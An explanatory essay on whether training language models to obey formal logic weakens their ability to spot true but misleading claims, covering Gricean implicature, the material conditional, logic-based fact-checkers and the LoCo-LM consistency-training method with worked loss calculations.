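# Should language models be trained to follow formal logic? The effect on spotting claims that are true but misleading

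## What logic licenses and what listeners infer

A claim can be true and still leave people believing something false. Suppose all of a program's tests fail, and the engineer who ran them reports that "some of the tests failed". The report is true because there are failed tests, but most people who hear it will wrongly conclude that other tests passed. The quoted sentence comes from *Entertain, then Cancel*, by Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), a study of how large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) interpret words like "some".

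Fact-checkers have to catch claims of this kind, and language models now do part of their work. Models also make reasoning errors and contradict themselves. One remedy is logic training, which here means any training that rewards a model for logical consistency, or that selects or generates data that obey formal rules. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that logic training may make a model worse at noticing when a true statement misleads. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on logic and then measured how well it catches misleading claims, so the evidence comes from studies that each address part of the question.

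### What follows from what

An inference is valid, meaning that its premises entail its conclusion, if the conclusion couldn't be false while the premises are true. The premises don't have to be true, so "all fish can sing" and "a trout is a fish" validly give "a trout can sing". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a sound argument as a valid one whose premises are all true. People who build fact-checking software also call a single claim sound if it follows validly from premises that someone has verified. The engineer's report that some tests failed is sound in this sense, because the evidence is that all the tests failed, which entails that some did as long as there was at least one test.

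The conclusion of a valid inference may be much weaker than its premises, and the logical meanings of everyday words make very weak conclusions easy to reach. In classical logic, "A or B" is true if at least one of its parts is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016). Both parts may therefore be true, and anyone who knows that the train is late can validly conclude that the train is late or the moon is made of cheese.

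The logician's "if" is odder. Logicians call it the material conditional, and it is false only when A is true and B is false.

| A | B | A or B | if A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

On the material reading, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. So "she didn't touch the wire" entails "if she touched the wire, she got a shock", even if the wire was dead. These results are called the paradoxes of material implication, and they get worse when people are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) describes someone who thinks the Republicans will probably lose an election, and who rejects the idea that they will double income tax if they win. Hardly anyone would call this person illogical, but on the material reading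 their opinions are grossly inconsistent, because a conditional whose first half is probably false is itself probably true.

There is a serious argument for the material conditional. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know is that at least one of them is red. You can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. That wouldn't follow from so little evidence if the word "if" required some further connection between the two halves of the sentence. The material conditional is also simple, and its peculiarities do little harm in mathematics. *In Defence of the Material Conditional (2026)* attributes its supposed faults to misapplication and misreading. Whoever is right about the meaning of "if", a program that uses words as logicians define them will approve sentences that no ordinary speaker would offer on the same evidence.

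### What speakers convey without saying it

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) thought it was broadly a mistake to see a gap between logical words and everyday ones, and that the mistake came from paying too little attention to how conversation works. People normally cooperate in conversation and hold each other to expectations that Grice called maxims. Speakers should have evidence for what they say, keep to the point and be clear. The maxim of quantity, that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires, matters most for misleading claims. Grice compared it to helping someone mend a car. If I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six.

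Listeners use these expectations to work out more than they hear. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The letter praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants to hear about philosophy, so the reader concludes that the teacher means to convey something awkward to write down, namely that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. In general, the listener reasons that the speaker said p and seems to be cooperating, which makes sense only if the speaker thinks q. The listener also reasons that the speaker knows the listener can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it.

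A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who says that Jo ate some of the cake and then adds that, in fact, Jo ate all of it. A speaker can't withdraw an entailment this way, because "Jo ate all of the cake; in fact, Jo ate none" is a contradiction. Context can also cancel an implicature, for instance when it is plain that the speaker is holding back. Every misleading claim of the engineer's type depends on the fact, noted by Grice, that a speaker's words can be true while their implicature is false.

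Some implicatures, which Grice called particularised, need a particular context. The praise in the reference letter would be simple praise if the job were teaching English. Another example, from Kou and colleagues, is answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves". A generalised implicature is one that a form of words normally carries unless something blocks it. If I say that X is meeting a woman this evening, you will infer, without any special background, that she is not his wife, mother or sister. The inferences from "some" to "not all" and from "or" to "not both" are also generalised implicatures.

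The step from "some" to "not all" is also the textbook scalar implicature, an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. John Stuart Mill described it in 1867, in a passage that von Fintel (2001) quotes in *Conditional Strengthening*. If I tell you that I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I didn't see them all, because if I had, I would most likely have said so. According to von Fintel, the listener first infers only that the speaker isn't convinced that it was all of them. To infer that the speaker believes it wasn't all of them, the listener has to assume that the speaker knows the facts. *Implicature*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example where that assumption is missing. Someone who is asked whether all athletes smoke and answers "some athletes smoke" would normally convey only that she doesn't know about the rest. The engineer's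 listeners infer "not all" because they assume that the engineer has seen all the results.

Two readings of "some" are therefore available. The literal reading is what the word strictly says (at least one, possibly all), and the pragmatic reading is what a listener would normally take the speaker to mean (some but not all). Jeretič and colleagues built a test set for language models around this difference, and gave each pair of sentences one label for each reading:

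| First sentence | Second sentence | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |

The bottom row shows the engineer's case. If the evidence is "all the tests failed" and the claim is "some of the tests failed", the evidence entails the claim on the literal reading and contradicts it on the pragmatic one. A fact-checking program has to choose between the labels "entailment" and "contradiction", and that choice determines whether it passes or flags the claim.

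"If" invites a similar inference. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" seems to convey that you won't get the money if you don't mow. The linguists Geis and Zwicky described this in 1971 and called it conditional perfection, which means hearing "if A, then B" as also saying "if not A, then not B". Von Fintel doubts that it is as regular as they thought. A child offered money for mowing might well ask whether cleaning the garage would earn it too, and an aunt who promises five dollars for a B on the next history test surely would also give it for an A. On this account, listeners reliably infer only that the money isn't unconditional. They infer full perfection when they expect a complete list of conditions, as with a rule that you may take a certain seat if you are disabled or over 70. A program meant to predict what readers infer would therefore wrongly flag many honest sentences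 as misleading if it treated every "if" as "if and only if".

Grice hoped to explain the oddities of the material conditional as sentences that are true but misleading to assert. This explanation works well for "or". If I know that John is in the pub and never goes near libraries, "he is either in the pub or in the library" is true but unhelpful, and I can hardly disbelieve it. But I can be fairly sure that John is in the pub and still disbelieve "if he's not in the pub, he's in the library". Conversational rules can't explain this difference, because nobody has asserted anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Grice's defence fails for "if", but grants that true conditionals can mislead. For example, someone who knows that all the players have flu might say "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", which would lead the listener to think the match could go ahead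 if it stays dry. Implicature therefore explains some of the gap between logic and everyday reasoning, and the meanings of the words probably explain some of it too.

### Two steps in catching a misleading claim

Chan and colleagues call content misleading when it is factually correct but conveys something false or unsupported. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, counts a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one the evidence warrants. This broader definition also covers false statements. Both definitions compare what readers take away with what the evidence supports, so a checker must predict the further conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim and then check those conclusions against the evidence.

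The prediction for the engineer's report is that readers will conclude that some tests passed. "Some passed" doesn't follow logically from "some failed", so predicting this inference takes pragmatic judgement. The checker then compares "some passed" with the test log and finds that it is false. A strict checker does better here than a charitable one. If the log lists ten failures and nothing else, a charitable checker might assume that the remaining tests passed and let the claim through, while a strict one would notice that the log leaves this open. Chan and colleagues propose a fact-checker along these lines, which uses a language model to predict the inferences and formal logic to check them.

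Formal tools are good at checking claims. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity (2026)*, a survey of such tools, includes VeriFin, which tests financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But those claims were literally false, so rejecting them didn't require guessing what readers would infer. The survey treats misleading claims as a real limit on formal methods, because soundness concerns what a claim strictly means, while misleadingness concerns how it is used. This limit also affects the common practice of splitting a claim into small statements before checking each one. Chan and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn and decided to leave her. Most readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it caused the decision. Splitting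 the sentence in two removes the implied order and cause, even though both halves may be true.

Yi tested how well five current models predict what readers infer, using 2,216 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The models saw each claim with a short description of its context, but not the evidence. When asked what a reader would probably conclude, they fully matched the reference answer in 84 to 97% of cases, though I would not rely heavily on these high figures. They did much worse at naming how a message misled, for example by omission or exaggeration. The best model at this, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.520 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is not very surprising given that the models lacked the evidence.

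A language model drafted the reference answers before people checked them, and the context descriptions sometimes nearly stated the inference. Only 63 of the claims were not misleading, so the test also shows little about false alarms. Still, the result suggests that recent models have a fair amount of the pragmatic judgement needed for the first step, predicting what listeners will infer. But if one model has to do both steps, logic training could improve its checking and worsen its prediction.

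### Training and thinking

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which is presumably where it picks up most of its feel for how people use "some" and "if". All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to predict the preferences and uses its scores as a reward. In a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL), the model is rewarded for good answers it produces, often using an automatic check such as whether a sum is right. Logic training can be added at any of these stages, as example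 answers or as a reward. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called thinking or a trace, before they answer. Kou and colleagues describe how users can often switch thinking off, limit its length or choose a level of effort. The reading a model chooses without thinking is its default reading. Thinking does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a model that reads "some" differently when it thinks has not learned anything new. A change in the default reading between one stage of training and the next is closer to the evidence required for the argument about logic training.

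## The tariff example and the argument against logic training

Suppose a fact-checking program has verified only that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Someone then asks it to check the claim that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. The claim is true, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so a program that accepts whatever follows from verified facts will accept it. But readers will think that other countries may face higher tariffs too, and the program has no evidence of that.

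This is the main example in the position paper that Chan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. They worry about a program deriving such a sentence from the information it has after someone else has written it, not about the program inventing one itself. From cases like this, they conclude that a checker can't rely on soundness to catch misleading claims, and that developers who want a model to catch such claims shouldn't train it to conform strictly to formal logic. The advice about training needs much more support than the point about soundness.

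### Five sentences from one fact

Chan and colleagues derive five sentences from the fact about France, each by a rule of classical or modal logic. In the table, A stands for "tariffs for France will go up 10%".

| Rule | Sentence | What readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| From A, derive "A or B" | Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Other European countries may face the rise too. |
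| From A, derive "A and A" | The fact about France stated twice, joined by "and". | Tariffs will go up 10% twice in a row. |
| From A, derive "if B, then A" | If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do decrease, tariffs won't go up 10%. |
| From A, derive "if not A, then B" | If tariffs for France don't go up 10%, French goods will flood our domestic market. | If tariffs do go up 10%, the market won't be flooded. |
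| From A, derive "possibly A" | It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | It is possible that they won't. |

For "or", they rely on a psychological theory that Johnson-Laird and Ragni discuss in *Reasoning about possibilities* (2025). On this theory, people who hear "A or B" assume each option is possible unless they learn otherwise, so they accept both "possibly A" and "possibly B". Neither step is valid in standard modal logic, the formal logic of possibility and necessity, because "A or B" can be true when one of them is impossible. The inference about other countries isn't exactly false, since a program that knows only about France can't rule out a rise elsewhere, but it misleads by suggesting that somebody has a reason to expect one.

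The doubled sentence adds nothing logically to the original. But readers expect a second clause to tell them something new, and they expect events to happen in the order they are told. They would therefore conclude that there will be two successive rises, for a total increase of 21%.

Both "if" sentences depend on the material conditional. Readers of the interest-rate sentence are likely to take "if" as "only if", and there is good evidence that people often do this. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave short scenarios to 313 people in four languages. In one, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and nobody had mowed it. In more than 88% of cases like this, people concluded that the promised thing hadn't happened. But when they read "if John is hungry, there is pizza in the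 oven" and learned that John wasn't hungry, in 57% of cases they still concluded that there was pizza. The interest-rate sentence is a forecast and seems closer to the promise than to the pizza sentence, so Chan and colleagues are probably right about how people would read it.

The sentence about French goods works differently. A politician might well say it, and a program using the material conditional would accept it merely because tariffs are going up, without looking at any evidence about imports. Chan and colleagues object that readers will conclude that the tariff protects the market. But even if readers don't conclude this, the warning has no support on the ordinary meaning of "if". A better formal account of conditionals could fix the program's mistake without modeling what readers infer.

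This sentence also shows how much meaning a translation into logic can lose. "If not A, then B" has the same truth table as "A or B", so a program that keeps only the formula can't distinguish the warning about French goods from "either tariffs for France will go up or French goods will flood our market". People do distinguish them, because the version with "if" suggests that the tariff will prevent the flood, while the version with "or" leaves open the possibility that it will happen anyway.

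Chan and colleagues cite two axioms of modal logic to derive "possibly A", but one of them is enough. T is the axiom that whatever is necessary is true. If it were necessary that tariffs stay the same, they would stay the same. They will rise, so it isn't necessary that they stay the same, and this is all that "possibly A" means in modal logic. Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe everyday possibility as a matter of degree, from impossible through barely possible to certain. Calling the rise "possible" therefore carries the scalar implicature that it isn't certain.

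The tariff example is the most persuasive of the five. Its sentence is short and ordinary, and it invites an inference that the evidence contradicts. A company misleads people in the same way when it has already decided to cut jobs but announces only that job cuts are possible.

### The fact-checkers under criticism

Chan and colleagues report no experiment, so they have not shown how any existing fact-checker handles the tariff sentences. They group together several kinds of program that use logic in different ways, and the programs' designs suggest that some are more exposed to the problem than others.

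*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) fits the description best. It has a language model translate a text into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". A theorem prover called Z3 then tests whether the premises entail the conclusion by searching for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the tariff example, tariffs would have to go up for France but not for "France or some other European countries". That is impossible, so the conclusion passes. However, Pei and colleagues designed FoVer to check step-by-step reasoning, not news claims. They also let the translating model add unstated common knowledge, so ordinary understanding can affect the result.

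*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents ProgramFC, which has a language model write a small program for each claim. To check whether James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program verifies Cameron's birthplace, asks who directed the film, verifies that person's birthplace and joins the two results with "and". The last step can also use "or" and "not". The tariff claim would presumably become two checks joined by "or", so it would pass if either check succeeded.

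Natural logic skips the translation and compares phrases in the claim directly with phrases in the evidence, as in Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), *ProoFVer*, and Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*. Each pair of phrases gets a label for how their meanings relate, such as being equivalent, excluding each other, or the evidence being narrower than the claim. The labels then move a simple machine between three states, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and its final state is the verdict. Strong and colleagues use the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*. The evidence dates the books to 1837 and 1836, which contradicts "was published before", so the machine ends in "refuted". In the tariff example, "France" is narrower than "France or some other European countries". This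 relation, called forward entailment, leaves the verdict at "supported".

Two of the programs leave the verdict to a language model. *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) describes FOLK, which splits a claim into parts, looks up each part with a web search and asks a model to judge them. One example is the claim that Lubabalo Kondlo won a silver medal at games inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. The medal is real but the games began that December, so the claim fails. FOLK joins the parts only with "and", so it would accept the doubled tariff sentence but cannot express the one with "or". Asghari, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this restriction, among other faults, in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Cost-Effective First-Order Logic Reformulation*. Their program uses logic only to spell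 out what the claim says. A powerful model translates the claim into full first-order logic and then back into plain English, and a cheaper model reads the result and gives a verdict.

In FoVer, a prover enforces the literal reading once the translation is done, while in the program by Asghari and colleagues the outcome depends on how the cheaper model reads "or". Strong and colleagues' system falls between the two, because a language model chooses the labels by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether one phrase holds given another. Logic training could change the verdicts of any program in which a model reads the claim this way, but it should make little difference to what Z3 does with a finished formula.

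Translating a sentence into logic can also introduce errors. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, the survey of formal methods that discusses VeriFin, that a prover checks only the formula it receives. If a model has mistranslated the sentence, the prover issues what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They found no study of how often this happens in fact-checking.

They also think the argument about misleading claims is weaker when the claim is arithmetic. A claim that revenue rose by 4% leaves little room for a reader to misunderstand "or" or "if". *VeriFin* (2026) takes the required figures from a company's official filings, works out the calculation without looking at the claim, and uses Z3 to check whether the claim matches. It is designed to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Financial claims can still mislead in other ways. For example, a correct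 growth figure creates a false impression if the speaker has picked an unusually bad year as the starting point.

### From soundness to training

The tariff examples show that a claim can be sound and still mislead. It doesn't follow that logic training is a mistake, any more than the limits of a thermometer show that nurses shouldn't learn to use one. To reach the advice about training, the argument needs three more premises:

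1. Catching misleading claims requires human-like inference.
2. Logic training weakens that inference in a language model.
3. Neither prompting nor a second model can restore what the training weakened.

Chan and colleagues give the strongest support for the claim that models need human-like inference. Their table shows that formal rules don't predict what people conclude, and they cite studies in which language models behave somewhat like people. Some models infer that coffee described as "warm" isn't hot. Others make human-like mistakes, such as judging an invalid argument to be valid because its conclusion sounds plausible.

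To separate harmless weak claims from harmful ones, some part of the system has to predict what people will infer. A program with no information about readers could still flag every claim that conveys no more than its evidence. This rule would catch all five tariff sentences, because four are logically weaker than the fact the checker already has and the fifth repeats it. But it would also flag almost every honest summary. For example, "A European country faces higher tariffs" is weaker than the fact about France, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

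Predicting an inference is different from making it, though. A linguist can explain why people take "some" to imply "not all" without making that inference in a proof. Chan and colleagues tend not to distinguish these abilities, and describe models' human-like reasoning tendencies and biases as useful. A checker needs to predict that readers will take the interest-rate sentence to mean "only if", but it doesn't need to interpret the sentence that way itself. It certainly doesn't need to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is plausible. If a model can learn to predict these inferences without tending to make them, the case against logic training is much weaker.

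Chan and colleagues offer very little support for the premise that logic training makes models worse at spotting claims that are true but misleading. In a single sentence, they cite three papers on training and warn that such methods "risk suppressing" the sensitivity that a checker needs. One of the methods rewards logical consistency, and the other two steer the training data towards reasoning that obeys formal rules. Chan and colleagues don't report measurements of a model before and after training, or explain how the suppression would happen.

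Suppose a model repeatedly sees that "A or B" follows from A, and loses reward whenever it infers "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". If it learns these rules as facts about the words "or" and "if", it may read those words literally in ordinary conversation too. But it could instead learn that the rules apply only to logic puzzles, as students presumably do when they take a logic course and still understand hints. The outcome probably depends on how varied the training is and how clearly its examples differ from everyday text.

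Morosi and colleagues offer a very indirect test. Among their 25 models, the reasoning-oriented ones were neither better nor worse at conditionals than the general-purpose ones, which gives no sign of general damage. But "reasoning-oriented" covers many kinds of training, most of them not logic training as such, and the models differed in many other ways. The studies that Chan and colleagues cite to show that models can learn pragmatic inference support both sides of the argument. If later training can improve the ability, it is more plausible that later training could harm it, but also that a developer could teach logic and pragmatics together.

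Chan and colleagues don't discuss whether prompting or a second model could restore the lost ability. Their proposal to separate prediction from checking suggests that a second model might well work. A developer could use a model without logic training for prediction and a prover or a logic-trained model for checking. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) lists several other options, including prompting techniques and training that rewards successful communication.

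It also describes an older family of programs that separate literal from pragmatic meaning by design. The best known is the Rational Speech Acts framework. These programs start from literal definitions and use Bayes' rule to work out why a speaker chose those words. Suppose half of all speakers know that tariffs will go up and the other half are unsure. Those who know say "possible" one time in ten, and those who are unsure always say it. A listener who hears "possible" should be about 91% confident that the speaker is unsure, because 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) is roughly 0.91. The word keeps its logical meaning, and the inference comes from the speaker's habits. But the program has to be given those habits, and if they come from a language model that no longer captures how people ordinarily use words, the calculation will give bad answers.

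How much this matters depends on which models the advice covers. Chan and colleagues direct it at models meant to predict human inference. If it covers only those, it amounts to recommending that fact-checkers pick a suitable model for the task, which is sensible and has little downside. The advice has more serious consequences if it covers general-purpose models. If developers gave all of those logic training, and it did the harm that Chan and colleagues fear, fact-checkers would have no unaffected model to use.

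Leaving out logic training could also make models worse at fact-checking. In *LOREFACT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) complain that most fact-checking systems verify facts one by one and ignore whether they support each other as the text claims. A text with a logical error can then count as factual because each statement in it is true. A model that is bad at logic would presumably miss more of these errors, so a developer who follows the advice against logic training may reduce one kind of mistake but increase another.

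### The objections

Chan and colleagues argue that checkers can't fix the soundness test by adding a further criterion, because both ways of combining the two fail. If a claim has to be sound and also meet the new criterion, the checker will reject good claims that aren't strictly valid. For instance, people reasonably infer from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%" that the Fed, the US central bank, possibly won't, but this doesn't follow in modal logic. If the checker rejects only claims that fail both tests, it will still pass every sentence in the table, because all of them are sound.

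This reply is right about those two combinations, but a checker could apply the criterion to what a claim conveys instead of to the claim itself. Chan and colleagues go on to recommend roughly that, so they haven't really refuted the suggestion. Their recommendation also has the same difficulty with the Fed. A checker that requires formal proof of everything readers infer would mark down the honest statement that a rate rise is possible, because it couldn't prove that the Fed might hold back.

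Another objection is that people who spread misinformation have no use for compound sentences with "or" and "if", since a blunt falsehood persuades better. Chan and colleagues answer that language models can produce misinformation on a large scale, and that someone could optimise them to get past logic-based filters. A model could then learn to write logically sound sentences that mislead, even if no human propagandist would bother. The worry is reasonable for any filter with a known weakness, but they predict this without giving an example of it happening. A simpler answer to the objection is that many misleading claims aren't compound. "Some of the tests failed" and "it is possible that tariffs will go up" contain neither "or" nor "if", and plenty of people have reasons to say such things.

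Showing users the derivation and letting them decide might also help. Chan and colleagues reply that many users won't read it or won't be able to tell from it that a claim is misleading, and that users who ask a language model to read it for them are again depending on a model's judgement. There is some evidence that people can follow such derivations. Krishna and colleagues found that people who knew nothing about natural logic correctly predicted ProoFVer's verdict 81.67% of the time when they saw its proofs, compared with 69.44% when they saw only the retrieved evidence.

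But predicting a verdict is easier than noticing that a supported claim gives a false impression. A derivation would probably still help in the tariff example because it shows the premise. Someone who sees "tariffs for France will go up 10%" above the claim doesn't have to guess why the claim mentions other countries. The derivation won't help people who later see the claim with only a "verified" label, and a long derivation would hide the premise among many other lines.

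One complaint is that nobody would write several of Chan and colleagues' sentences, and they answer it only partly. No one joins a sentence to itself with "and" to report a single tariff rise. Someone who knows that tariffs for France are going up also has little reason to add "or some other European countries". Chan and colleagues cite real sentences with "or", including one from a Federal Reserve press conference and one from a BBC report. The BBC reported that fire may have spread through the plane and caused an explosion, or the jet may have caught fire after hitting something on the ground. These examples show that news and official statements often use "or". But the people who wrote them didn't know which possibility was true, so the sentences were honest and informative.

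The BBC sentence does suggest a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose investigators later establish that the jet hit an object and then caught fire. A checker with this new fact would still pass the old sentence, since one of its halves is true, and people who read it with a fresh "verified" label would think the cause was still unknown. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because people still read claims after the uncertainty behind them has been resolved, and a checker usually has more information than the original speaker did. Such cases, along with weak words such as "some" and "possible", would test logic-trained models better than most of the sentences in the table.

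## Rewarding consistent answers: the LoCo-LM method

Meta's model Llama 2 70B answers "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. It also accepts that an albatross is a virus. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report these contradictions in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* and propose a way to train models to avoid them. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs, short for logically consistent language models. Chan and colleagues have this method in mind when they warn against rewarding logical consistency.

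Llama 2 is an old model, but newer ones still make this kind of mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeat the same answer in 37 to 71% of cases when "not" is added to a question, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 stayed consistent across rewordings of the same logic problem 86.6% of the time, but only 50% when the problem contained nested negations. A prompting technique made no difference to either version of GPT-5.4 tested, which is a reason to look at training.

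### From yes-or-no answers to a loss

Calanzone and colleagues first ask the model a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and treat the probability that its next word is "yes" as the strength of its belief. They then write a rule that connects several beliefs, such as "if a daffodil is a flower, then a daffodil is mortal". The "if" is the material conditional, so the rule is violated only if the daffodil is a flower but isn't mortal.

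Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "flower" and 0.6 to "mortal". Multiplying the probabilities gives the weight of each combination:

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |

The probabilities of the allowed combinations add up to 0.64. The semantic loss is minus the natural logarithm of this total, here 0.446. It would be zero if the model gave the forbidden combination zero probability. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss for every rule in the training set.

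Listing every combination becomes impractical for larger rules, because a rule about 20 facts has more than a million of them. Calanzone and colleagues therefore compile each rule into a circuit, a small network of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. One of their examples combines two rules: if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal, and if it breathes, it is an animal. Both rules hold if the albatross is an animal, whatever the other two facts are, or if all three facts are false. If a, b and c are the probabilities of "animal", "bird" and "breathes", the total is a + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds on their main dataset.

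### Satisfying a rule for the wrong reason

Training can reduce the daffodil loss in two ways. If it raises "mortal" from 0.6 to 0.9, the allowed total rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.094. If it instead lowers "flower" from 0.9 to 0.1, the total rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.041. So the model can satisfy the rule very well by assigning a low probability to the claim that a daffodil is a flower.

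Whether training mainly raises the probability of the conclusion or lowers that of the premise depends on the model's starting probabilities. If each step changes the log-odds of the two answers, the ratio of the push on the premise to the push on the conclusion is (1 − p) to q, where p is the probability of the premise and q that of the conclusion. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, training pushes six times harder towards "mortal" than away from "flower". When p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, it pushes four times harder away from "flower" than towards "mortal". A model that starts with a low probability for the conclusion may therefore learn to give the premise a low probability too, which is reasonable if the conclusion is false but harmful if it is true.

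This problem is older than LoCo-LM, and *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) proposed a different loss to avoid it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a version with handwritten digits. A network gets no labelled 6s and has to learn to recognise them from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 upside down. The network can satisfy the rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9, but then it learns nothing about 6s.

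Calanzone and colleagues prevent this with a factual version of the rule, which includes the premise's truth value from a database. If the database lists a daffodil as a flower, only the top row of the table counts, and the starting loss is 0.616. Raising "mortal" to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.211, while lowering "flower" to 0.1 increases it to 2.813, so denying the premise no longer reduces the loss. If the premise is false in the database, the model has to reject it, but the probability it gives the conclusion doesn't affect the loss.

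Multiplying the probabilities causes a less obvious problem, because it assumes that the model's answers are independent. A model that can't determine whether a statement is true might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both the statement and its negation. These probabilities are sensible and add up to 1. But multiplying them implies a 50% chance of the same answer to both, so under a rule that exactly one of the two is true, the loss is 0.693. A model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of only 0.198, whether or not it is right, so the loss favours confidence over justified uncertainty.

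Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) attributes earlier warnings to a non-standard version of the semantic loss, and reports that assuming independence helps learning. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply that this defence relied on a problem without real ambiguity. They trained a network to tell whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different. In 11 of 20 runs, the network got this right while confidently classifying every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Calanzone and colleagues accept that the assumption can bias what a model learns. Overconfidence would be a fault in a fact-checker, which often has to detect that the evidence leaves a question open.

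### What the tests measured

The main tests use BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules about animals, plants and a few other things. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven entities, including the albatross and the daffodil, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85 others. Calanzone and colleagues first compared their method with ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate solver to change its answers until they are consistent. With the small question-answering model Macaw-Large, LoCo-LM scored 0.96 for factual accuracy and 0.99 for consistency with the "if" rules, while ConCoRD scored 0.91 on both.

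Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts had an accuracy score of only 0.03. About 90% of the facts are false, so the model learned to call nearly everything false. But when Calanzone and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train a model on a random 75% of all the training facts, it matched LoCo-LM on consistency and slightly beat it on accuracy, so the rules are most useful when facts are scarce.

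They then trained three versions of Llama 2 7B: one on negation rules, one on factual "if" rules, and one on both. In the table, "accuracy" is an F1 score, which falls when a model misses truths or accepts falsehoods. "Negation" is how often a model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The average also includes three other consistency scores.

| Model | Accuracy | "If" rules | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
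|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted to reason first | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| LoCo-LM, negation rules | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
| LoCo-LM, factual "if" rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
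| LoCo-LM, both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

The combined version has the best average, well ahead of a model ten times its size. The version trained only on "if" rules has nearly perfect accuracy on plain statements, but its negation score fell from 0.34 before training to 0.01, meaning it gives almost the same answers when the statements contain "not". Training on "if" therefore seems to have ruined the model's handling of "not", and adding negation rules to the training repaired it.

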